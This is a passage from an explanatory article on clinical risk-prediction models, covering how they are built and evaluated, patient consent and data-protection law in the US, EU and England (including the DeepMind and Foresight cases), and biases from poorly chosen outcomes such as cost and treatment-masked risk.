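# Predictive analytics in clinical care: patient consent, missed harms and over-reliance on risk models

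## Clinical risk models and the concerns they raise

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program, fitted to the records of past patients, that estimates how likely a patient is to have an outcome such as sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), sudden deterioration on the ward, readmission after discharge, or death. Doctors have always made such estimates in their heads, but software now makes them for whole hospitals at once. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) report in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* that 71% of US acute care hospitals had predictive tools in their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. About 92% of those hospitals used the tools to predict inpatients' risks or how their condition would develop. The figures come from a survey that about half of the hospitals answered.

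The arguments over clinical risk models concern patient consent (whether patients should know about a model or have a say in its use), unnoticed harms, and the danger that clinicians will rely on a risk score instead of assessing the patient carefully.

### Building a model and putting it in front of a clinician

Developers start by choosing an outcome and a group of past patients for whom they know whether it happened. For each patient they take what the record held at some earlier moment, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A fitting procedure then searches for the weights that bring the predictions closest to what happened. In logistic regression, a common and fairly simple method, the result is one equation:

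log(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1·x1 + b2·x2 + … + bk·xk

Here p is the patient's estimated risk, the x's are the patient's measurements and the b's are the weights learned from past patients. When a new patient arrives, the software fills in the x's and solves for p. The b's stay the same until someone refits the model. Other methods, such as neural networks, replace the equation with a far larger model. Amarasingham, Audet and colleagues (2016), in *Consensus Statement on Electronic Health Predictive Analytics*, note that a neural network with hundreds of variables may be harder to interpret than a logistic regression with twelve.

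*Multicenter development and validation of a risk stratification tool for ward patients* (2014), a study in five hospitals, describes a typical clinical risk model. The model uses vital signs, laboratory results and demographics to predict a combined outcome of cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward. Its method, discrete-time survival analysis, divides each hospital stay into blocks of time and estimates, for each block, the chance that a patient who has not yet had the outcome will have it next. A patient's estimated risk can therefore change from one day to the next.

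The result may appear to clinicians as a number in the chart, beside the pulse and temperature, where it has no effect unless someone looks at it. It may trigger an alert, a page or pop-up that interrupts a nurse or doctor when the score reaches a set level. Or it may appear in a ranked list, which a rapid response team or discharge planner works through from the top. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of the hospitals using predictive tools had some from the company that supplies their record system, which is how a single product such as the Epic Sepsis Model came to run in hundreds of US hospitals.

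Scores of this sort are older than the software. APACHE II, which dates from 1985 and estimates the risk of death in intensive care, uses few enough variables that a clinician can calculate it by hand. SOFA, which grades organ failure, is similarly short. Cohen and Graver (2017), in *Cops, Docs, and Code*, a comparison of prediction in medicine and policing, repeat the usual explanation that a person had to enter and tally the values. Most early scores for ordinary wards were cruder still. According to the five-hospital study, they were based on subjective opinion in individual hospitals and used only vital signs.

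Electronic records removed that limit. "When everything is on paper, you can't use that data," Dana Edelson, who helped develop the eCART risk score, said in Chicago Health's *Big Data Goes Bedside*. eCART recalculates each inpatient's risk of cardiac arrest in real time. In tests on data from two Chicago-area health systems, it gave hours or days of warning instead of minutes, according to UChicago Medicine's *A statistical crystal ball*. Chicago Health reports that cardiac arrests at the University of Chicago's hospital fell by about half after it adopted eCART in 2015, even though it was treating more and sicker patients. This before-and-after figure comes from one hospital with no comparison group, so other improvements in those years may account for part of the drop. Some systems now rescore every inpatient every few minutes.

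### Measuring how often a model is wrong

In a hypothetical example, a hospital has 1,000 inpatients, 40 of whom develop sepsis. A model gives each patient a risk score and flags the patient or sends an alert if the score is at or above a threshold chosen by the hospital. At the chosen threshold, the model flags 100 patients, 24 of whom develop sepsis.

The model did not flag the other 16 septic patients, who are called missed patients or false negatives. The 76 flags for patients without sepsis are false alerts. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 24 of 100, or 24%.

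The hospital can move the threshold. Suppose the same model, on the same invented patients, performs as follows:

| Threshold | Patients flagged | Septic patients found | Missed patients | False alerts | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 12 | 28 | 18 | 30% | 40% |
| Middle | 100 | 24 | 16 | 76 | 60% | 24% |
| Low | 250 | 34 | 6 | 216 | 85% | 14% |

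Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds ten more septic patients but adds 140 false alerts, or fourteen for each extra patient found. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a delayed diagnosis harms a patient and how a false alert affects the staff and the person they treat needlessly. Someone makes these medical and moral judgements, knowingly or not, whenever a hospital switches on a model. In practice, a model that rescores patients every few minutes may send several alerts about one person, so anyone quoting a positive predictive value needs to specify whether it is calculated per patient or per alert.

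Positive predictive value also depends on how common the outcome is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients developed sepsis and the model separated sick patients from well ones exactly as before, the middle threshold would catch 6 of the 10 and produce about 78 false alerts. The positive predictive value would drop from 24% to about 7%.

Developers usually report a different figure first, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of septic patients flagged against the share of non-septic patients flagged at every possible threshold. Joining the points for the three thresholds in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.85.

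The invented model's AUROC would count as a good result. Emory University (2018) reported a similar AUROC, 0.83 to 0.85, for a sepsis model that its researchers trained on three years of data, including 31,000 intensive care admissions, and then checked on records from another hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Yet three of every four alerts from the invented model are wrong at its middle threshold. The AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use, and does not depend on how rare the outcome is. Amarasingham and colleagues therefore ask developers to report more than a single statistic and tell users how many patients the model would have correctly identified at different thresholds in their own clinical setting.

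Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If software halved every probability, the order of the patients, and so the AUROC, would stay the same, but a doctor who read "10%" for a patient whose true risk was 20% might well send that patient home. Some risk scores, such as APACHE II's point total, are not probabilities, so a score of 20 does not mean a 20% risk.

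### The questions Cohen and his colleagues raised in 2014

Much of the ethical discussion of these models goes back to *The legal and ethical concerns that arise from using complex predictive analytics* (Cohen, Amarasingham and colleagues, 2014), published in the July issue of *Health Affairs*. The article brought together law, bioethics and model-building. I. Glenn Cohen teaches law at Harvard, Ruben Amarasingham headed a Dallas organisation that develops such models, and their co-authors were Anand Shah, Bin Xie and the physician and ethicist Bernard Lo.

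The article's central example is hypothetical. A physician must decide whether to send a patient with moderate organ dysfunction to intensive care. Working out the patient's risk of cardiac arrest would take hours, and the answer would not be very accurate. The imagined model could give this risk for each of a thousand inpatients every second and pick out those who would benefit most from an intensive care bed. According to a passage of the article that the Society of Hospital Medicine reproduced on its blog, high-risk patients would go there only if they or their surrogates agreed, and the model might also identify low-risk patients who could safely leave intensive care or never enter it. A later version might weigh staffing and patients' goals, and advise administrators on whom to admit.

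The example moves quickly from risk to benefit, but the patient most likely to arrest is not always the one whom intensive care would help most. It also puts the physician in an awkward position, because the article allows that a model may recommend withholding a possibly useful treatment from patients who are less likely to gain from it. In *Health care predictive analytics*, a commentary for The Incidental Economist, Bill Gardner points out that people accept this for intensive care because everyone can see that the beds are scarce. He doubts they would accept it for an expensive drug or a place on a surgical waiting list, where patients expect their doctor to argue for them. In his view, any problem lies in the choice the prediction serves and in who designed it.

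Cohen and his co-authors group their questions by the four phases of a model's life cycle, starting with data acquisition. They ask whether developers should have to get patients' explicit consent to use their records, only give notice, or do neither, and whether records can be truly anonymized. They conclude that developers may use existing records without explicit consent if they follow federal rules on research and privacy. They also ask whose records are included, since a model can work poorly for groups that rarely appear in its data.

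For the second phase, building and validating the model, Cohen and colleagues ask how rigorous validation must be and who decides that, whether developers must disclose the main variables, and whether doctors will trust a "black box", a model whose workings they cannot inspect. Disclosure conflicts with the developer's interest in protecting its intellectual property. Cohen and colleagues recommend involving patients in governance from the earliest stage, before the important choices become hard to change.

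Patients first encounter the model in the third phase, when it is tested in real settings. This raises the questions of whether patients must consent to its use or only be notified when they enter the hospital, who is liable if a prediction is misleading, and whether a high score should start some treatment by default unless the doctor cancels it. Such a default gets care to patients quickly, but it also means that doctors have to make an effort to withhold treatment rather than to give it.

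The fourth phase, wider use, raises the question of whether the hospitals whose patients supplied the data can afford the finished product, and the article suggests graduated licence fees. It again stresses that physicians should keep the power to override the model. Cohen and Graver quote its warning that, although a doctor is right to override many computerised alerts, the habit may lead her to ignore a critical one, and her record of overrides may count against her in court. They also quote its point that hospital doctors hand patients over so often that the one who receives the prediction may know nothing of the patient's values.

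Cohen's later slides for the US Food and Drug Administration, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Health Care*, keep the framework's four phases and add auditing and the role of the regulator.

In the same issue of *Health Affairs*, a companion article, *Implementing electronic health care predictive analytics* (Amarasingham, Patzer and colleagues, 2014), calls for a monitoring team in each health system and for steps to ensure that electronic systems do not "replace or crowd out" decisions by physicians and patients. Crowding out is the subtler danger, because doctors who still have the final say can come to use their own judgement less when the score arrives first and the ward is busy.

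Two years later, a panel of 17 experts produced the consensus statement already mentioned. Amarasingham's organisation assembled the panel with money from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. The panel recommended sharing data for building and testing models, setting standards for transparency and validation, weighing risks against benefits for individuals as well as for society, setting up self-regulation and certification, and training clinicians to understand predictions. Its members came from universities, foundations, health systems, model developers and government agencies. The list does not include patients, which is odd given the 2014 advice on governance.

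The panel took a narrower view of consent than the 2014 article. It asked only whether a model's use should be a condition of care, like that of other decision software, and what sort of notification patients should get. It preferred to start regulation with voluntary bodies because it feared that strict rules would discourage new models in a young field. The panel also conceded that the quality of available models varied widely and that nobody could tell how thoroughly vendors had assessed commercial ones. These problems are a fair argument for certification, but they give less support for keeping it voluntary.

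### Missed harm

The statement also warns that a model may help a population as a whole while seriously harming some groups or individuals within it. Such harm is easy to overlook, and the term *missed harm* covers two ways this can happen.

One concern is that a model can miss patients who need treatment. The 16 septic patients below the threshold in the invented hospital get no alert, and a clinician who has come to expect one may be reassured when none comes. This can delay treatment, and Emory University's *Life-saving predictions from the ICU* (2018) cites clinical studies in which every hour of delay in giving antibiotics raised the risk of death. A hospital can find these patients afterwards by searching its records for sepsis cases that never triggered an alert.

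The other kind of missed harm is damage caused by using the model that nobody measures. Some of the 76 patients with false alerts may receive antibiotics they do not need. Nurses who answer those alerts have less time for other patients, and after enough false alerts they may stop responding promptly (alert fatigue). In the intensive care example, a patient whom the ranking kept on the ward might arrest there, and her chart would record the arrest but not the ranking. To find such harm, a hospital has to compare what happens to patients with and without the model. Of the hospitals using predictive tools in 2024, 79% told Chang and colleagues that they evaluated or monitored at least some of them after introduction, and 58% that they did so for all or most; a further 18% did not know.

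## Using patients' records to build a model: consent, notice and opting out

A developer needs the records of thousands of hospital patients to build a model that predicts sepsis, and few of those patients expected their records to be used this way. In 2014, Cohen and colleagues recommended that developers be allowed to use such records without explicit consent if they follow federal rules. The strength of that recommendation depends on how well those rules protect patients.

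### American law

In the United States, the main rules come from HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, which governs what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with identifiable records.

The simplest way to avoid asking patients for consent is to de-identify their records. HIPAA stops applying to a record once the hospital has removed 18 kinds of identifier, or once an expert has certified that the risk of anyone identifying the patient is very small. The 18 include names, record numbers and all dates more exact than the year. Removing dates is a problem for a sepsis model, which needs data on what happened in the hours before a patient's blood pressure fell. Developers can convert dates into hours since admission, get an expert's certification, or ask for a "limited data set", which keeps the dates. HIPAA still protects a limited data set, and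 the recipient must sign an agreement not to re-identify anyone.

Under HIPAA, a hospital may also use fully identifiable records for its own "health care operations", which include quality improvement but not projects whose main purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge. Fitting a readmission model to the hospital's own patients to plan its discharges therefore counts as quality improvement, while running the same code on the same records to publish a method counts as research. The hospital itself declares the purpose, and HIPAA requires no outside review of the quality project.

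Research on identifiable records needs each patient's authorization unless an institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people, waives it. The board must find that the project poses minimal risk to privacy and that researchers could not practicably do it without both the waiver and the identifiable data. Practicability usually decides the matter, because a developer with 100,000 records, many from patients who have moved or died, can easily argue that asking everyone is impracticable. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates some risk models as medical devices, has allowed similar waivers for minimal-risk studies since January 2024.

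These routes remain open in 2026, and none lets patients veto the use of their records. Hospitals must give patients a privacy notice that mentions such uses in general terms. A patient may ask a hospital not to use her record for health care operations, but the hospital can refuse.

*Dinerstein v. Google* showed how little a patient can do after a hospital has shared their records. The University of Chicago had given Google patients' records from 2009 to 2016 for building models of readmission, death and length of stay. The records had no names, but they included dates of service and doctors' free-text notes. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued in 2019, arguing that Google could identify patients by matching admission dates to the location data it holds on phone users. The university's contract forbade Google to try, and Dinerstein did not allege that it had. A federal district court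 dismissed the case in 2020 because he had shown no financial loss. In July 2023 an appeals court held that he lacked standing to sue, because a risk that nobody had acted on was not a concrete injury. Neither court found that re-identification was impossible. Patients also cannot sue under HIPAA.

### European and English law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing health data unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception, but hospitals and researchers more often rely on those for providing health care, for public health, or for scientific research under a national or EU law with safeguards. They also need a general legal basis, such as a task in the public interest. The GDPR still covers pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, although the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that such data may not be personal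 for a recipient who has no realistic means of identifying the patient.

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025. From March 2029, it will require hospitals to supply records through national access bodies for purposes that include training and testing algorithms. Anyone who wants to use the records will need a permit and will work in a secure computing environment. Patients will be able to opt out without giving a reason, though member states may override their refusal for some public-interest purposes.

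The UK kept an amended GDPR after leaving the EU, and its doctors also owe patients a common-law duty of confidence. In England, patients who object to research use have two separate opt-outs to register. The national data opt-out, introduced in 2018, stops health bodies using confidential patient information for research and planning, but generally does not apply to de-identified data. According to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*, 3,619,104 people had registered this opt-out by November 2024, or 5.40% of those registered with a general practitioner (GP). A "type 1" objection, which patients lodge with their GP's practice, stops the practice sending out their records for anything except their own care, according to NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices*.

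### The Royal Free hospital and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave Google's AI company DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. Streams used a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and was not trained on the records, but the legal question would have been the same for a risk model. The trust treated the transfer as part of patients' direct care, for which English practice presumes consent. But most of the 1.6 million patients had no kidney injury and could not benefit from the test.

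In a letter leaked in May 2017, the National Data Guardian, the government's adviser on patient confidentiality, called this an "inappropriate legal basis", The Verge reported. That July the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, ruled that the deal had broken data protection law, according to The Verge's *Google’s DeepMind and UK hospitals made illegal deal for health data*. It imposed no fine, and the trust agreed to an audit and kept the app. ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"* reports that a review panel appointed by DeepMind also criticised the agreement's lack of clarity but found no breach of contract. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected a damages claim on behalf of all 1.6 million patients, because the claimant could not show that every one of them had suffered more than a trivial loss of privacy. The regulator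 had at least found the hospital at fault, which no one did in Dinerstein's case.

### Foresight

Foresight is a generative model that predicts what comes next in a patient's medical history from their past diagnoses, admissions and prescriptions. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it inside a secure computing environment run by NHS England, which leads the health service in England. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The data included GP records that NHS England had begun collecting in 2020 for work on Covid-19.

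The researchers publicised the model in May 2025 as a way to predict heart attacks and new diagnoses. The joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that it had not known about this use of the Covid data. It asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the ICO. In June, Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that NHS England had paused the project. NHS England said that only approved researchers had worked on the data, that staff checked any results before release, and that a GP advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement.

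The dispute was about what the GPs' advisers had reviewed. The privacy campaign group medConfidential points out in a complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), that the advisers discussed a broad agreement on Covid research in 2020 and 2021, while work on Foresight began in 2023. A research consortium's board approved individual projects under that agreement. The government told Parliament that each project also needed the approval of an NHS representative, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS*, a page of written answers. So the researchers did not simply approve their own work, but this does not answer the GPs' objection, because their advisers apparently never considered an AI model.

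The consortium's other projects give some grounds for suspicion. NHS England's independent data advisory group declined to support most of those awaiting a start in June 2025, according to medConfidential, which cites the minutes.

According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO's investigation made no finding against Foresight's use of the data. The ICO accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project, and it held NHS England responsible for the data, not Health Data Research UK, the institute behind the consortium. In August 2026 the researchers posted a preprint. They had trained several versions of the model and measured their predictions, but before the pause they had not asked to take any results out of the secure environment. According to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), they have not since applied for approval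 through the ordinary route, and the project remains paused. medConfidential is an openly hostile critic, so its reading of motives deserves less trust than the minutes and the preprint it quotes.

Meanwhile the government has widened the use of the pandemic GP collection. Since February 2026, NHS England has been able to pass coded GP records to studies whose participants agreed to this, such as UK Biobank, a large volunteer study. medConfidential (2026) calls this a breach of the promise that the collection was for Covid alone. That is a fair complaint, but the new service at least has the consent of the patients whose records it releases, which Foresight never had. Because both uses draw on one collection, a patient with a type 1 objection is left out of the study even if she has explicitly agreed to join it, according to NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research Service*.

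### Five ways to involve patients

Individual consent, in which researchers ask each patient about each project, respects patients' wishes most directly. It suits a study that recruits a few hundred people and collects new data from them. To use old records, staff would have to trace every former patient, and people who received dozens of requests would soon stop reading them. In *Informed Consent, Redefined*, Emma Kondrup, a computer science student, argues that there is also a problem of principle, because a patient may agree to one purpose while what the model learned from the data affects all its later predictions. She is criticizing current data protection law, but her argument is also a reason to doubt that a better consent form would solve the problem.

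With broad consent, a hospital asks patients once to allow a described range of future research. Patients can refuse, and researchers don't have to ask again for each model. But the request is vague, and a patient who agreed to "medical research" in 2015 could hardly have pictured Foresight. American research rules also discourage hospitals from seeking broad consent, because a review board can waive consent for research on a patient's identifiable records if she was never asked, but not if she refused.

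An opt-out keeps nearly everyone in the data and lets those who object strongly leave. It gives patients a choice only if they know about it and it covers the use they object to. The opt-out for the Foresight model did not meet the second condition. ZME Science reported that the model left out people who had refused to share GP records, but that their refusal did not cover hospital visits, vaccinations or national registries.

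Notice tells patients how their records are being used but does not let them opt out. It takes little to provide, and patients want it. *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* (Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 199 American adults. About 64% were comfortable with developers using their medical information to build AI tools, 91% wanted to know if this happened, and 83% thought they should be paid. The sample limits what these figures show. Half the respondents were Black, but only nine were Latinx and four Indigenous, so the survey gives almost no information about Latinx or Indigenous views. Respondents were recruited through an academic medical centre and a research database. More than half were under 35, and about three-quarters had a university degree. There was no comparison group of white patients, and respondents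 who were uncomfortable would not necessarily refuse. Still, the gap between 64% and 91% suggests that many people who accept the use of their records want to be told about it.

Some health systems tell patients how their records are used and let them opt out. In the Australian project described in *The OMOP common data model in Australian primary care data*, medical practices agree to share records under an ethics waiver of individual consent, and posters and websites tell patients that they can withdraw. A poster reaches only patients who visit the practice and notice it, so this is weaker than a letter, but it is more than most American patients get.

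Cohen and colleagues recommended governance with patient members, which gives a few people a say on behalf of many. It can address questions that an individual consent form cannot, such as whether a company should get the data. A citizens' panel in *Citizens' views on sharing their health data* was readier to agree to research when it saw competent researchers, a public benefit and effective oversight. This kind of governance can still fall short, as it did with Foresight. Members of the public helped to approve the project through the consortium's own process, but their approval did not satisfy the GPs. Doctors who guard patients' records also have interests of their own. In May 2026 the British Medical Association urged GPs to withhold patient data from outside organisations as part of a contract dispute (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*).

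### Do refusals skew the data?

Developers' most practical objection to asking patients for consent is that those who refuse differ from those who agree, so a model built only on the records of patients who agree will misjudge later patients. The severity of this problem depends on which patients refuse and how many.

Take a group of past patients with identical measurements, a proportion p of whom had the outcome. Suppose a share a1 of those with the outcome stay in the data, and a share a0 of those without it. The odds of the outcome in the remaining data are then

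(a1 / a0) × p / (1 − p)

If the ratio a1/a0 is the same for every kind of patient, a logistic regression estimates the right weights for age, blood pressure and other predictors, and only its constant term b0 is wrong. The model still ranks patients correctly, so its AUROC barely falls, but its calibration gets worse.

In an invented example, 5.4% of patients without the outcome opt out, about the English rate, and 10.8% of those with it. A model trained on the remaining records would give a patient whose true risk is 20% a prediction of about 19%, a trivial error. If a hospital instead asks everyone for permission, and 60% of patients without the outcome agree but only 30% of those with it, the same patient would get a prediction of about 11%, roughly half the true risk. If the outcome is death and only survivors can answer, the data contain no deaths, so a model can't learn to predict them.

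The argument is therefore strong against asking former patients for consent one by one, but weak against an opt-out that few people use. An opt-out could do more harm if refusals depend on the outcome and the measurements together, for instance if frail patients who deteriorate are especially likely to object, because the model's weights would then shift as well. It could also do more harm if a low national refusal rate hides a small community where many refuse, because the model would then have few cases from that community to learn from.

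Skipping consent also doesn't guarantee complete data. NHS England presents Foresight's scale as a way to cover minority groups and rare diseases, but the data already lacked the GP records of people with type 1 objections. Secrecy can also increase refusals. When the government announced a new collection of GP records in 2021, with little publicity, more than a million people registered opt-outs that summer and the plan collapsed. Rinderknecht and colleagues fear a similar effect in communities with a history of medical exploitation, where ignoring people's concerns could further reduce their participation in research. Developers who are concerned about skewed data therefore have reason to tell patients early.

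### Who bears the risk, and for whom?

The other argument is moral. A past patient who never agreed to the use of her records bears the risk that someone will identify her or leak her history, while later patients, and perhaps a company, benefit.

One reply appeals to a duty of easy rescue, which says you should prevent serious harm to others when doing so is almost no burden to you. The Australian project's account of its waiver relies on this idea. The duty holds only when the burden is small and the benefit large, and neither is certain here. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. Foresight's data left out the children's dates of birth but kept the dates of her maternity care, and that combination of dates is almost certainly unique to her. Anyone who recognised it could read everything else linked to her code. They would first have to get into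 the secure environment and break its rules, so this is unlikely, but the harm could be severe. No patient has yet benefited from Foresight.

A second reply is that today's patients benefit from models that earlier patients' records made possible, so it would be unfair for them to take that help and contribute nothing. This argument is strongest in a public service that treats everybody, and weaker when a company sells the finished model and the hospital that supplied the records cannot afford it. The wish for payment expressed in the survey may reflect the same sense of fairness. The law review article *Healthy Predictions* (2016) also questions whether collecting health data on a vast scale will remedy discrimination in health care or merely erode privacy.

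Asking patients for consent would not make their data safer. UK Biobank's participants all volunteered, and medConfidential reports that copies of their data still leaked online. Consent does let patients choose whether to take that risk, so those who want to use records without it owe patients unusually good protection. Fierce Healthcare's *Big data's burgeoning healthcare role causes increased legal, ethical concerns* reports that Cohen compared this exchange to a see-saw, with consent on one side and privacy and de-identification on the other. But the detail that makes records useful to a model also makes them hard to de-identify. An expert whom the Science Media Centre quoted on Foresight called privacy in powerful generative models "an open, unsolved scientific problem" and wanted such models to stay under strict NHS control.

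The 2014 recommendation is easiest to defend when a hospital keeps the records on its own systems and builds a small model for its own patients. It is harder to defend when records go to a company, or when developers train a large model on a whole country's medical histories. For those projects, an opt-out that also covers de-identified data, with publicity for each project and independent approval, would reduce accuracy only slightly and give people a real way to refuse. Patients need to be able to opt out before training, because deleting their records from the database afterwards does not remove what the model has already learned from them, and retraining a model of Foresight's size for each person who objects would be prohibitively expensive.

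## Choosing the outcome the model predicts

Developers must choose the event the model will predict. Clinicians want to know who is getting sicker or who needs more help, but hospital records have no field for either. The records contain diagnosis codes, test results, transfers, bills and deaths, and developers use one or more of these as a stand-in. They then test the model against the same kind of record, so the test will not reveal a bad stand-in. A model can therefore perform well while missing the harm that matters to patients.

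### Predicting cost in place of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the systems use commercial risk models to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used models, as applied at a large academic hospital. They had the model's inputs and scores, and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The model used the previous year's insurance claims and left out race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

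The researchers compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

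The gap arose because the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year, which it did well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport and work, mistrust, and the way doctors treat Black patients. If a health system spent, for example, $2,000 per condition on one group and $1,600 on another, a predicted cost of $8,000 would mean four conditions in the first group and five in the second. Predicting cost more accurately would not close that gap.

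To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues built three new models from the same patients' data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. They then looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores on each model.

| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
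| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost made it somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. It also nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model flagged.

Doctors made the final decision about who joined the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. Eligibility rules also affected enrolment, so the figures do not prove that doctors deferred to the score, but they are a reason not to rely on a doctor's review to correct for a badly chosen outcome.

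The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried an outcome that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. GovTech's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* reports that New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary sold the model, to show that it did not discriminate or to stop using it. The company replied that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost, but hospitals were using it to find sick people. In December 2019 two senators asked federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about such bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more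 to address bias*.

The number of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure too. A patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so if Black patients see doctors less often, the true gap may be larger than the study shows. The study also assumes, as health systems do, that the sickest patients gain most from extra help. This is the same leap from risk to benefit as in the 2014 intensive care example.

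Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, call what a model should predict its "ideal target" and the recorded variable it is trained to predict its "actual target". They found mismatches between the two in many other tools. A clinic may want to know who will choose to skip an appointment, but its model predicts who will miss one for any reason, including being unable to get there. A model meant to predict new heart failure may instead predict when a doctor bills an insurer for it. The five-hospital ward model described earlier has a milder version of the problem, since one of its outcomes is transfer to intensive care, which depends on free beds and staff decisions as well as illness.

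Standard tests do not find such mismatches, because they only compare predictions with the outcome the model was trained to predict. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) makes the same point about the usual validity checks, which cost would have passed as a measure. Software can help compare alternatives once somebody has thought of them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method that used only 1,024 patients to compare three outcomes people had proposed for the care management problem.

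### Risk hidden by treatment

Even death, which hospitals record reliably, can be a misleading outcome to predict. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one set of patients a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a simpler system that produced readable rules had learned a misleading one, that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

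Asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often than other patients in the records because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. Suppose 20 of every 100 asthmatic patients would die if they stayed at home, but only 5 die after intensive care. A model built from the records would estimate their risk of death at 5%, and a doctor who relied on that estimate to send such a patient home would expose her to a 20% risk. The model estimates the risk under the usual treatment, but the doctor needs to know the risk without it. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the mistake, because the asthmatic patients among them also went to intensive care.

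The researchers assumed that the neural network had picked up the same pattern. They could have retrained the network without the asthma data, but they could not see what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received intensive treatment and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, because they could correct its weight for asthma by hand.

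Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with 14,199 pneumonia patients and a newer kind of model. It adds up a separate curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs, so a clinician can inspect them all. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce accuracy here. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with lung disease or past chest pain had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

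A clinician can flatten the asthma curve to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Flattening it treats asthmatic patients like everyone else, which still understates their risk if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. The records cannot show how much to raise the risk because they contain so few untreated asthmatic patients. Either correction also depends on someone noticing the problem. Doctors would question the asthma rule, but a slightly reduced predicted risk among patients with chest pain is easier to overlook.

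Early treatment can prevent the outcome a sepsis model is meant to predict. A patient who gets antibiotics early because she looks ill may never develop organ failure, so her record may show no sepsis. Once a model is in use, its alerts can also change who gets treated.

### Three definitions of sepsis

No single test shows whether a patient has sepsis, so hospitals and researchers use different definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested one model against three of them in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a New England health system. The health system had trained the model, the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, on about 250,000 of its own patients' visits. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores,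 so they could not affect treatment.

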